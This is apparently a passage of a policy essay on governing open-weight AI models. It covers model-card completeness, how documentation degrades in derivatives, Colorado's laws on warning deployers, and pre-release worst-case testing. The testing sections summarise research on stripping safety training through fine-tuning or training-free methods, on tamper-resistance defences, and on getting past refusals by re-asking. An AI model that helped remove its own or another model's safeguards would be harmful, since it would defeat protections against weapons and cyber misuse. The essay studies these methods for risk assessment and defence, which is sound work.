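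The card is still useful because D can learn from it that drug names are a weak point and compare its figure with D's own. It would be more useful if A also published the test questions and the code for running them, because C could then test the compressed file the same way and D could add notes from its own patients. This would make up for much of A's ignorance, since other people could repeat A's tests on versions that A has never seen.

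A's advice on safeguards is harder to reuse. A might write that the model refuses to give dosages without a warning, but fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so A cannot promise that D's version still refuses.

### How complete model cards are

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It also counted words related to safety in the cards, using categories from the US standards agency NIST. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. That is worrying because so many other models are derived from Qwen, but a word count is a crude measure, since a card can mention bias many times without reporting a test for it.

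The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on eleven subjects, with three levels of completeness for each. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. They often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations, but rarely in depth. The cards are therefore far more useful for getting a model running than for deciding whether to use it.

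Figures for less popular models look much worse. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered about 98,000 Hugging Face models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. About 73% of the models had an entry for the licence and 39% for datasets, but only 16.7% had one for technical limitations and 9.8% for a safety risk assessment.

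Those percentages probably understate what the cards contain, because the same measurement found no entry for intended use in any model, which can't be true of the cards themselves. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which studied what popular Hugging Face models have in common, found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards. One of them, the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, describes misuse, out-of-scope uses, limitations and bias. The measurement probably missed information that was not in a form the inventory could capture. A hospital that checks hundreds of models automatically would likewise miss a warning written in ordinary paragraphs.

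An earlier study, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), supports this. Of 159,000 Hugging Face models, 14% had documentation that disclosed their training datasets and 18% had information about bias. These figures count a student's abandoned experiment as much as Qwen, so they exaggerate how often users find a model card without this information. They may still be a fair guide to C's page, since small uploaders make many of the derivatives.

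*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the leading developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how each developed its flagship model, what the model can do, and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the rest from public information. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

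Among the companies that published their flagship models' weights, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models assessed, which included IBM's Granite 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, so the scores are at least one model generation old. They still show that a developer can release a model's weights and document it thoroughly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba could have disclosed much more, and not knowing who deploys their models is a poor excuse for saying little about them.

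An Index score is only a rough guide to what D would learn. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, including water use and the developer's organisation chart. Others, such as those on risk evaluations and documentation for responsible use, are more relevant to D. Companies often published results without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. If A's training data included the questions from a medical exam, the model's score on that exam tells D little about how well it will perform with new patients.

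The average fell from 58 in 2024, and Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its earlier level. Part of the drop probably comes from a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and the researchers made some old ones stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

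One of the new scoring rules could be useful to lawmakers. Companies had complained that they could not report facts held by someone else, such as a cloud provider's energy use. Wan and colleagues now give credit to a developer that says it lacks the information and names the party that has it. A documentation law could apply the same rule to developers of open-weight models. A developer would state that it doesn't know how people use its downloaded model, and would refer readers to any hosts or platforms that know more.

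### What happens to documentation in derivatives

D downloaded C's file, so it sees C's card first. If C linked to B's page and B linked to A's, D can reach A's card in two clicks. If either link is missing, D may not know that A's card exists. Uploaders don't have to name a parent model, and many chains of links are incomplete.

The text of the cards also deteriorates. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared cards across Hugging Face model families and found that derivatives' cards tend to be shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Some shortening is harmless. C needn't repeat forty pages about A's training if it links to them and describes its compression method. But if the limitations section of C's card contains only the template text "More information needed", with no link, D learns nothing from it about the model's limitations.

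If C copied A's whole card, D would find A's test scores on C's page and could easily take them for the scores of C's file. In a good derivative card, C would mark which statements came from A, which C has checked again and which no longer apply. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises an earlier study that recommended adding fields for versions and attribution to documentation standards. Those fields would help with this, if uploaders filled them in.

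EU law does little to fill gaps in the documentation passed down the chain. A modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it makes a significant change, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than a third of the original training compute. B and C will hardly ever reach that threshold. Even if B did, it would only have to document its own changes. That would be enough when read alongside A's documentation, but if A is exempt, D has to combine B's account with whatever A chose to put in its public model card.

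In the example, A may be exempt from the duty to inform downstream providers, and B and C are not providers. D could therefore be running a model that nobody had to document for it under Article 53, beyond the basic usage information that A published to qualify for the exemption. If the Act also treats D as the provider of an AI system, D must meet its own obligations with whatever information it can find. Modifiers, unlike A, know which model they started from and what they changed, so requiring them to disclose both would close part of this gap.

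### Whether anyone reads the documentation

Sceptics can reasonably call much of this a formality. A nurse using D's system will never open a model card, and a careless deployer can ignore it.

There is some evidence that people who choose models care about documentation. *Learning From the Best* found that documentation was among the features associated with popular models, particularly content that helps people understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. Good model cards may attract users, but it is equally possible that well-funded developers write better cards and would have had more users anyway. The study measured features such as a card's length and whether it had links or code, but not whether it explained risks, so the result shows little about demand for warnings.

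Business customers may be a better sign of demand for documentation. The three highest-scoring companies in the 2025 Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank or hospital that must justify its choice of software has reason to ask for documentation, which gives suppliers that depend on such customers a reason to provide it. However, the Index measures what companies disclose, not whether customers read it, and companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers also scored considerably higher.

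The duty to keep documentation current resembles what some developers already do after releasing a model. *When Models Meet Users* cites research finding that, later in a model's life on Hugging Face, changes to its weights become less common relative to updates to its documentation and settings. However, only people who return to the model's page will see an updated card.

These studies do not show how often a card has led a deployer to choose another model or add a safeguard. But documentation can be worthwhile even with few readers if they are the people who choose or build on the model. B may read A's card before deciding whether to build a medical model on A's model. A software vendor that reads the section on drug names can add a check that protects every clinic it supplies, including clinics whose staff have never heard of A.

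## What a releaser can know about models that others will change

A developer who has to disclose known risks must decide which version of the model to describe. Firm A's test results hold for the file it uploaded, but not for the altered copy that clinic D runs or for a version whose safeguards a stranger has removed. Firm A cannot test versions that do not exist yet, but before release it can make similar changes itself and measure the effects.

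### Why tests of the released version are not enough

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often their models refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures describe only the released version. OpenAI conducted their study before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After OpenAI trained it to comply and gave it further training in biology, it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

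Tse and colleagues therefore advise releasers to think about a range of variants rather than a single system. Some people will run A's model unchanged, some will adapt it to a trade or a language, and a few will want to use it to do harm. A needs different tests for honest modifiers, who want the safeguards to keep working, than for attackers, who want to remove them.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards

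*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence from Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. The problem also affects closed models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed and customers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI could inspect the data its customers submitted, while a developer who releases open weights cannot inspect the data others use to fine-tune them.

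Those models are now very old, but later work suggests the same thing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. When they then fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working.

Fine-tuning can also add faults that the original model did not have. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned for security work, with the general model it came from. Fine-tuning made the model better at classifying the kinds of input in its training data but easier to fool with altered inputs, sometimes through a change as small as capitalization. Standard tests did not reveal this weakness. The paper proposes comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to find the tasks on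 which it changed most, then testing those harder. B could do this for its medical model, but A could not do it before release because B's model did not exist yet.

A releaser that doesn't know who will fine-tune its model can still use the model card to warn them that refusals may not survive fine-tuning, even on harmless data such as medical notes. The warning would be more useful if the releaser fine-tuned the model on a few common kinds of data, compressed it to the usual sizes, and published how much protection each change removes.

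### Worst-case testing

In a worst-case test, the releaser modifies its own model as an attacker would and measures how much the result could help with serious harm. Tse and colleagues explain that questioning the released model gives a lower bound on what someone could get out of the weights. Tampering with the weights first gives a better idea of the upper bound, provided the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers.

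Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They studied Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. One removal method fine-tuned the model on only 51 harmful requests with answers, and another needed no training. The Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons with their safeguards intact, and up to 95% with the safeguards removed. Their accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge barely changed, which suggests that safety training had taught the models to refuse without removing the knowledge.

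Dombrowski and colleagues combined the two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on the knowledge test

The safety gap is the difference between this figure with and without safeguards. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raised the share of requests answered from 5% to 95% for both models, the small model's figure would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large one's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap grows with size because larger models answer more accurately. Most of the original models, with safeguards intact, stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no increase.

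The measure is crude. Dombrowski and colleagues did not check whether the answers to dangerous requests were correct, partly because a public answer key would itself be dangerous. The knowledge test is also easy to game, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. The smallest model's 55% therefore shows rather little knowledge, and the real difference between small and large models is probably bigger than the difference in their scores. Neither family had safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also had a drawback for the attacker, since it lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the method without training did not.

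In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker. This attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained two specialised versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

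The biology version was trained using a web browser, specialist datasets and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. It improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

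Training the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking exercises hardly improved it. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the attacks in simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues observed that most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, which training on hacking did little to fix.

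OpenAI had set a threshold it called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached the threshold. OpenAI then released the model.

Tse and colleagues explain why simulating a team with millions of dollars can help a releaser learn about novices. They divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources close to a developer's own. If a professional team has already published a version without safeguards, ordinary users need not modify anything, so one capable modifier can give many unskilled people the worst-case model.

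Few releasers test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

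Before releasing its Inkling models in July 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company's post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, reports that these versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models. It gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how close the results were.

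Cost only partly explains the neglect. Few companies could repeat OpenAI's study, which relied on in-house training software and private datasets. But the software from Dombrowski and colleagues can remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight graphics processors. Any company that trained a model of that size can afford such a test, even if it cannot afford to imitate the strongest attackers.

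### Whether safeguards can survive tampering

If A could build safeguards that nobody could remove, it would know much more about the versions other people run. According to *A Few Steps Further (2026)*, an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still useful. A defence therefore works if it prevents compliance, or if forcing the model to comply makes it useless.

So far, defences added after the main training have not held up well. Their inventors often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *A Few Steps Further* argues that such defences weaken as training continues, so a developer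 who stops a test early may overestimate them.

Filtering the training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on text with or without material related to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. The other used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

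O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of threat-related scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after training could withstand. The harmless fine-tuning that defeated circuit breaking did not restore the knowledge.

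The main weakness appeared when the models did not have to recall the information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right paper may not need much help from a model. This weakness therefore matters most when the hard part is understanding the paper.

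How well filtering works also depends on how thoroughly the developer does it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. A model can presumably learn most of a subject from half the usual text. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research as a whole that filtering can work for knowledge of a broad scientific field but does little to control simpler tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. They consider the question open for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

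In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering. They trained small models on filtered text and, every 50 steps, also trained the models to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

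| Method (model with about 1 billion weights) | Fine-tuning needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Undoing suppression took three times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering in the smallest models and twenty times as much in the largest. That trend is encouraging, but it would have to continue up to leading open-weight models, which are hundreds of times larger than the largest tested. The suppressed model lost slightly more biology knowledge than the filtered one and little else. But an attacker could easily pay for two million tokens of fine-tuning, which is about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

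The filtered models stopped resisting after 100,000 tokens in this study but resisted 300 million in O'Brien's. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a larger one answers questions about biological threats. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 models against nine kinds of tampering under common rules, describes a crisis in the field because studies use different attacks, attackers and measures. If A wrote in its model card that its safeguards "withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning", readers would learn little unless A also stated the data, the method and the test.

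Even the best of these results may not hinder attackers much. O'Brien's attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether collecting the right training data would hold attackers back. A well-filtered model might stop a casual user or a careless B, but A should not tell anyone that it would stop a determined team.

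### Risk compared with what is already available

A worst-case test shows what an attacker could do with A's model, but the attacker may be able to do the same with another one. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk if A releases the model − risk if A does not

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed by early 2025 that open release should be judged this way. The difference can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

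How much capability a release adds depends on which models it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three open models already performed about as well as the released gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but did not advance the frontier much. They did not give the competing models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They also used a version of o3 without refusals, assuming that attackers could get similar help from the public version by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent questions.

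Counting closed models in the baseline makes an open release look safer. Critics can fairly object that only a closed model's developer can cut off someone who tricks the model. On this view, A should compare its model mainly with other open-weight models, and closed models' lead over open ones is valuable because it gives defenders time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that lead for cybersecurity in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,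 which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warned that it does not show whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's testing centre, provided some evidence on this before the end of July. It found Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, significantly less capable than the latest closed models. Kimi K3 was still better than GLM-5.2,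 as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes, so the best open model had improved within about a month.

A gap this short supports arguments both for and against release. Holding back a model that is no better than its open competitors protects almost nobody, but delaying one that is well ahead of them could give defenders several months to prepare. The gap also lets A use published tests of today's closed models to estimate roughly what open-weight models, including its own next one, may be able to do by the middle of next year.

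Using marginal risk as the only test has a serious flaw, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the best open model scores 50, and every developer accepts an increase of 4 points as too small to matter. The first release brings the best score to 54, and the next developer measures from there. After eight such releases the best score is 82, which is above the danger level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a stricter threshold.

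An absolute limit would stop the series, but it would put the whole burden on whoever reaches the limit first. It would block the developer at 82 but not the one at 78, even though the second adds no more than the first did. That seems unfair to the second developer, but I see no better place to draw the line if the danger does begin at 80.

### Foreseeing misuse without knowing who will commit it

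The evidence on fine-tuning suggests that a releaser can foresee the removal of safeguards even if it doesn't know who will deploy its model. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 open-weight models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. A can first remove them from its own model and measure the result. An insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Similarly, A can predict that stripped versions of its model will exist, and roughly what they will be able to do, without knowing who will deploy them.

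A can also foresee the kinds of people who might misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer that wrote "one chemistry graduate with $5,000 and six months" would have to design a different test from one that wrote "a state laboratory". Describing the attacker in advance also makes it harder to choose an attacker that suits the results afterwards.

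But foreseeing that people will remove safeguards is different from foreseeing harm. People have many reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. Perplexity, a search company, published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek-R1 that would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will probably lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. The insurer has records of past fires, but A has no comparable record of how often a stripped model leads to a disaster. The count of 7,000 models shows how common removal is, but not how often the models are seriously misused.

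Defenders of open release can add that the makers of knives, cars and web browsers also foresee misuse. This is a good reply to the claim that foreseeability alone is enough to condemn a release. It is a weaker reply to the claim that A should test for the misuse it foresees, since carmakers must crash-test their cars without knowing who will drive them. The danger a particular release adds then matters a great deal, and A can estimate it before publishing.

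The argument therefore supports a duty to test the model without its safeguards, to consider the results when deciding on release, and to disclose them to someone. Whether A should also pay for harm done with a modified version is a separate question, and laws differ on it.

Developers should be careful about what they disclose, because a detailed account of a worst-case test could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their methods and did not release the modified models. Dombrowski and colleagues published their dangerous questions without answers. Clinic D would gain little from such details. It needs to know that refusals may have disappeared from its copy, and A can give that warning to everyone. The full results are more useful to regulators and people who defend against attacks, whom A knows how to reach.

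### What worst-case tests miss

A test before release uses the tools available at the time. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser and a command line, and acknowledged that more elaborate software, which divides a task among several copies of a model and keeps track of progress, might have produced better results. People will keep improving such software after A has published its weights. A model that fails at hacking because it manages its time badly could become more dangerous, with no change to its weights, when someone writes a program that manages its time for it. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. That many attempts would expose an attacker on a live system, but someone searching published code for faults could make them in private, and falling prices make them cheaper every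 year.

A can repeat its tests as tools improve. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or release method. If the weights are already public, a bad result can no longer prevent their release, but A can still warn people about it.

Other people's models are harder to allow for. An attacker can merge A's model with another, use one to train the other, or have several work together. OpenAI did not test gpt-oss in combination with other models, and listed this among its study's limits. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have hardly begun to test tamper-resistant models against merging, compression or training on another model's answers. A could test its model in combination with a few popular ones, but not with one that a competitor will release next spring. If A filtered virology out of its training data and the competitor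 did not, a merger of the two models may contain virology knowledge that A's model lacks.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can prove a system dangerous but cannot prove it safe. OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss good at hacking is evidence that others would struggle too, since OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers. It is weaker evidence about an attacker with better training data than OpenAI's, which included no examples of previously unknown faults in real software.

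These tests may miss the harms most likely to affect clinic D. Worst-case studies concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks because a single success could be catastrophic, whereas D's notes sometimes name the wrong drug. That error involves no attacker, and removing the model's refusals would not reveal it. It might come from A's training data, B's fine-tuning, C's compression or the way D's software shortens long records before passing them to the model.

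If A thought of medicine as a likely use, it could look for some of these faults by compressing its model and rechecking drug names, but it could not reproduce D's software or patients. Even if D traces the errors to A's weights, A will learn of the fault only when somebody reports it, and by then many other clinics may be running the same model.

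## Warning deployers about risks found after release

Suppose a pharmacist notices that software built on firm A's model turned a prescription for ".5 mg" into "5 mg", a tenfold overdose, and writes to A. A runs sample prescriptions through its own copy and finds the same mistake in 2% of doses written without a leading zero. A now knows that a model run by strangers has a dangerous fault. The law determines which of them A must warn, but A depends on B and C to pass the warning on.

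Colorado has legislated twice on warnings from AI developers to deployers, and its two laws treat unknown deployers differently.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The developer of such a system would have had to disclose risks of discrimination to the state's attorney general and to "all known deployers or other developers" of the system. It would have had to do so within 90 days after its own testing showed that the deployed system had caused or probably caused discrimination, or after a deployer sent it a credible report of this.

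The duty covered only risks of unlawful discrimination arising from the system's intended uses. A would not have had to report the misread doses unless they affected, say, patients with limited English more than others.

The Act's documentation rules applied to developers who give a system away, and listed model cards as one way to supply the information "to the extent feasible". The warning duty made no allowance for feasibility, but it covered only "known" deployers, which limited it in much the same way.

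### The 2026 replacement

The 2024 Act never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops the 90-day deadline, the report to the attorney general and the focus on discrimination. The new law applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision about someone. Developers of such technology must make information about its known limitations and risks available to each deployer. They must also notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates and of changes to the technology's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation.

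A developer may put the details in public release notes, but only if it also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The direct message can be short, but the developer still needs each deployer's contact details.

This wording doesn't clearly cover a newly discovered fault. The better reading is that the discovery changes the model's stated limitations, but if the model has always misread doses, a developer could argue that nothing has changed and there is nothing to announce. The duty to make known risks available probably covers the fault anyway, since it isn't limited to what the developer knew at release.

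### Who counts as a developer

The new law defines developers narrowly, so A probably doesn't have to notify deployers it has never heard of, even though the law says "each deployer" rather than "known deployers".

The law defines a developer as someone who does business in Colorado and either offers a covered system commercially, makes a component intended for one, or modifies a system so that it becomes one. It excludes an earlier developer if someone unaffiliated with that developer changes the system's intended use by modifying it. It also excludes the maker of a component that someone else built into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. Even developers who aren't excluded owe notices only for systems that were marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to influence such decisions.

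Clinic D falls outside the law for other reasons. The law exempts most health-care providers in Colorado and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees from these provisions. It also excludes tools that people use only to draft or summarise information for human review. So neither Colorado law would require A to warn D about the doses.

Suppose firm G fine-tunes A's model to rank people who apply to rent flats, publishes the weights for that purpose, and a landlord in Denver uses the rankings to choose tenants. G changed the model's intended use, so G, not A, is the developer. G must send direct notice of material changes to every landlord who uses its weights, but it doesn't know who they are. The duty has moved from a large company to a firm that may have only two people. If G were instead a hobbyist in another state who earns nothing from the weights, it might not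 be "doing business in Colorado", in which case nobody would owe the landlord a notice.

G could require people to register before downloading the model. If it doesn't, the law's grace period may not help it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a developer 60 days to fix a violation, but only if he thinks a fix is possible, and he may decide it isn't if G cannot find the people it has to notify. Rejected tenants may also be unable to learn which system was used. They can ask the landlord for its name, version and developer, but the landlord only has to pass on what the developer provided.

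### What the word "known" does

The case for limiting a warning duty to known deployers is that developers cannot contact deployers they have no way of identifying, and a law that punished developers for failing to do so would amount to a ban on open release.

A's known deployers are a small and unrepresentative group, mostly customers of its paid service and companies with support contracts. A would probably warn these deployers anyway. D has no relationship with A and gets no help from it, so it needs a warning more than they do, but it has no right to one.

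Like any actual-knowledge standard, the limit also gives A a reason not to look for risks. Under the 2024 Act, A could have avoided one of the two events that started the 90-day clock by not testing its model after release. The Act tried to counter this with a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination. But the Act presumed that developers who met its specific requirements had taken reasonable care, and a developer that had discovered nothing had no warnings to send.

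Under the 2026 law, what a developer knows about the uses of its model affects whether it has to send warnings, rather than who should receive them. Under the old Act, an email from a landlord who used A's model would have added one name to A's list. Under the new law, the same email could make A lose one of its exclusions, because A would then have actual knowledge that someone had built its model into a covered system. A would still have other defences. For instance, awareness of a use triggers the duties only if the use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses", and A has no contract with the landlord. Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise A not to ask people what they use the model for.

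Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to make a limited effort to identify deployers and to give public notice for any they don't find. Colorado's law already mentions public release notes, so a small amendment would be enough. G could then comply without knowing the landlord's name.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), sets out a duty for "midstream developers", which build someone else's covered system into their own covered product. They would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and give it to everyone downstream. In the draft's example, a company that sells an application built on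 other firms' language models would have to obtain those firms' documentation "to the extent possible".

That would help pass information along, but A's general-purpose model usually isn't a covered system, so A may have no documentation that the rule would require anyone to pass on. The draft also cites the wrong section of the law for this documentation, the one on deployers' notices to consumers.

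The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a rule that presumes deployers know where their vendors and data brokers got personal data. He wants deployers to identify only their direct source. The dispute concerns data, not model faults, but it suggests that companies with contracts and invoices also struggle to identify anyone beyond the companies they deal with directly. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules.

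Crenshaw also complained that the final rules would appear shortly before the law takes effect. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which would probably spare G. Crenshaw points out, though, that this statement isn't binding.

A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. Later that month, a magistrate judge approved an agreement to suspend enforcement (HR Dive, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie, the parties asked for the pause to last until Colorado had issued rules under the Act or its successor and the court had decided whether to grant an injunction. Mills (2026) wrote in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026),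 in *A view from DC*, nevertheless expected the new law to start on time. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties, so they could take effect in January with no one able to enforce them.

### Where A's warning stops

Suppose A wants to warn everyone about the misread doses, whether or not a law requires it. It has four obvious ways to do so.

| What A does | Who learns of the fault | Why clinic D may not |
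|---|---|---|
| Emails the people it knows | Paying customers, and B if it filled in A's download form | B and C would have to pass the message on, and C doesn't have D's address |
| Adds a warning to its model card | People who return to A's page | D got its file from C's page |
| Asks the hosting platform to send an alert | Users who were logged in when they downloaded A's files, and perhaps uploaders who named A's model as a parent | D downloaded C's file, possibly without an account |
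| Publishes a corrected version | People who look for a new version | D's file stays the same until B and C rebuild theirs and D replaces it |

A warning passed from A to B to C to D can fail at each step. If B, C and D each have a 50% chance of seeing it and acting on it, it succeeds one time in eight, and if each has an 80% chance, it succeeds about half the time. An alert sent directly to everyone who has uploaded a derivative would improve the odds by skipping B, but it would reach C only if C had named A's model as an ancestor.

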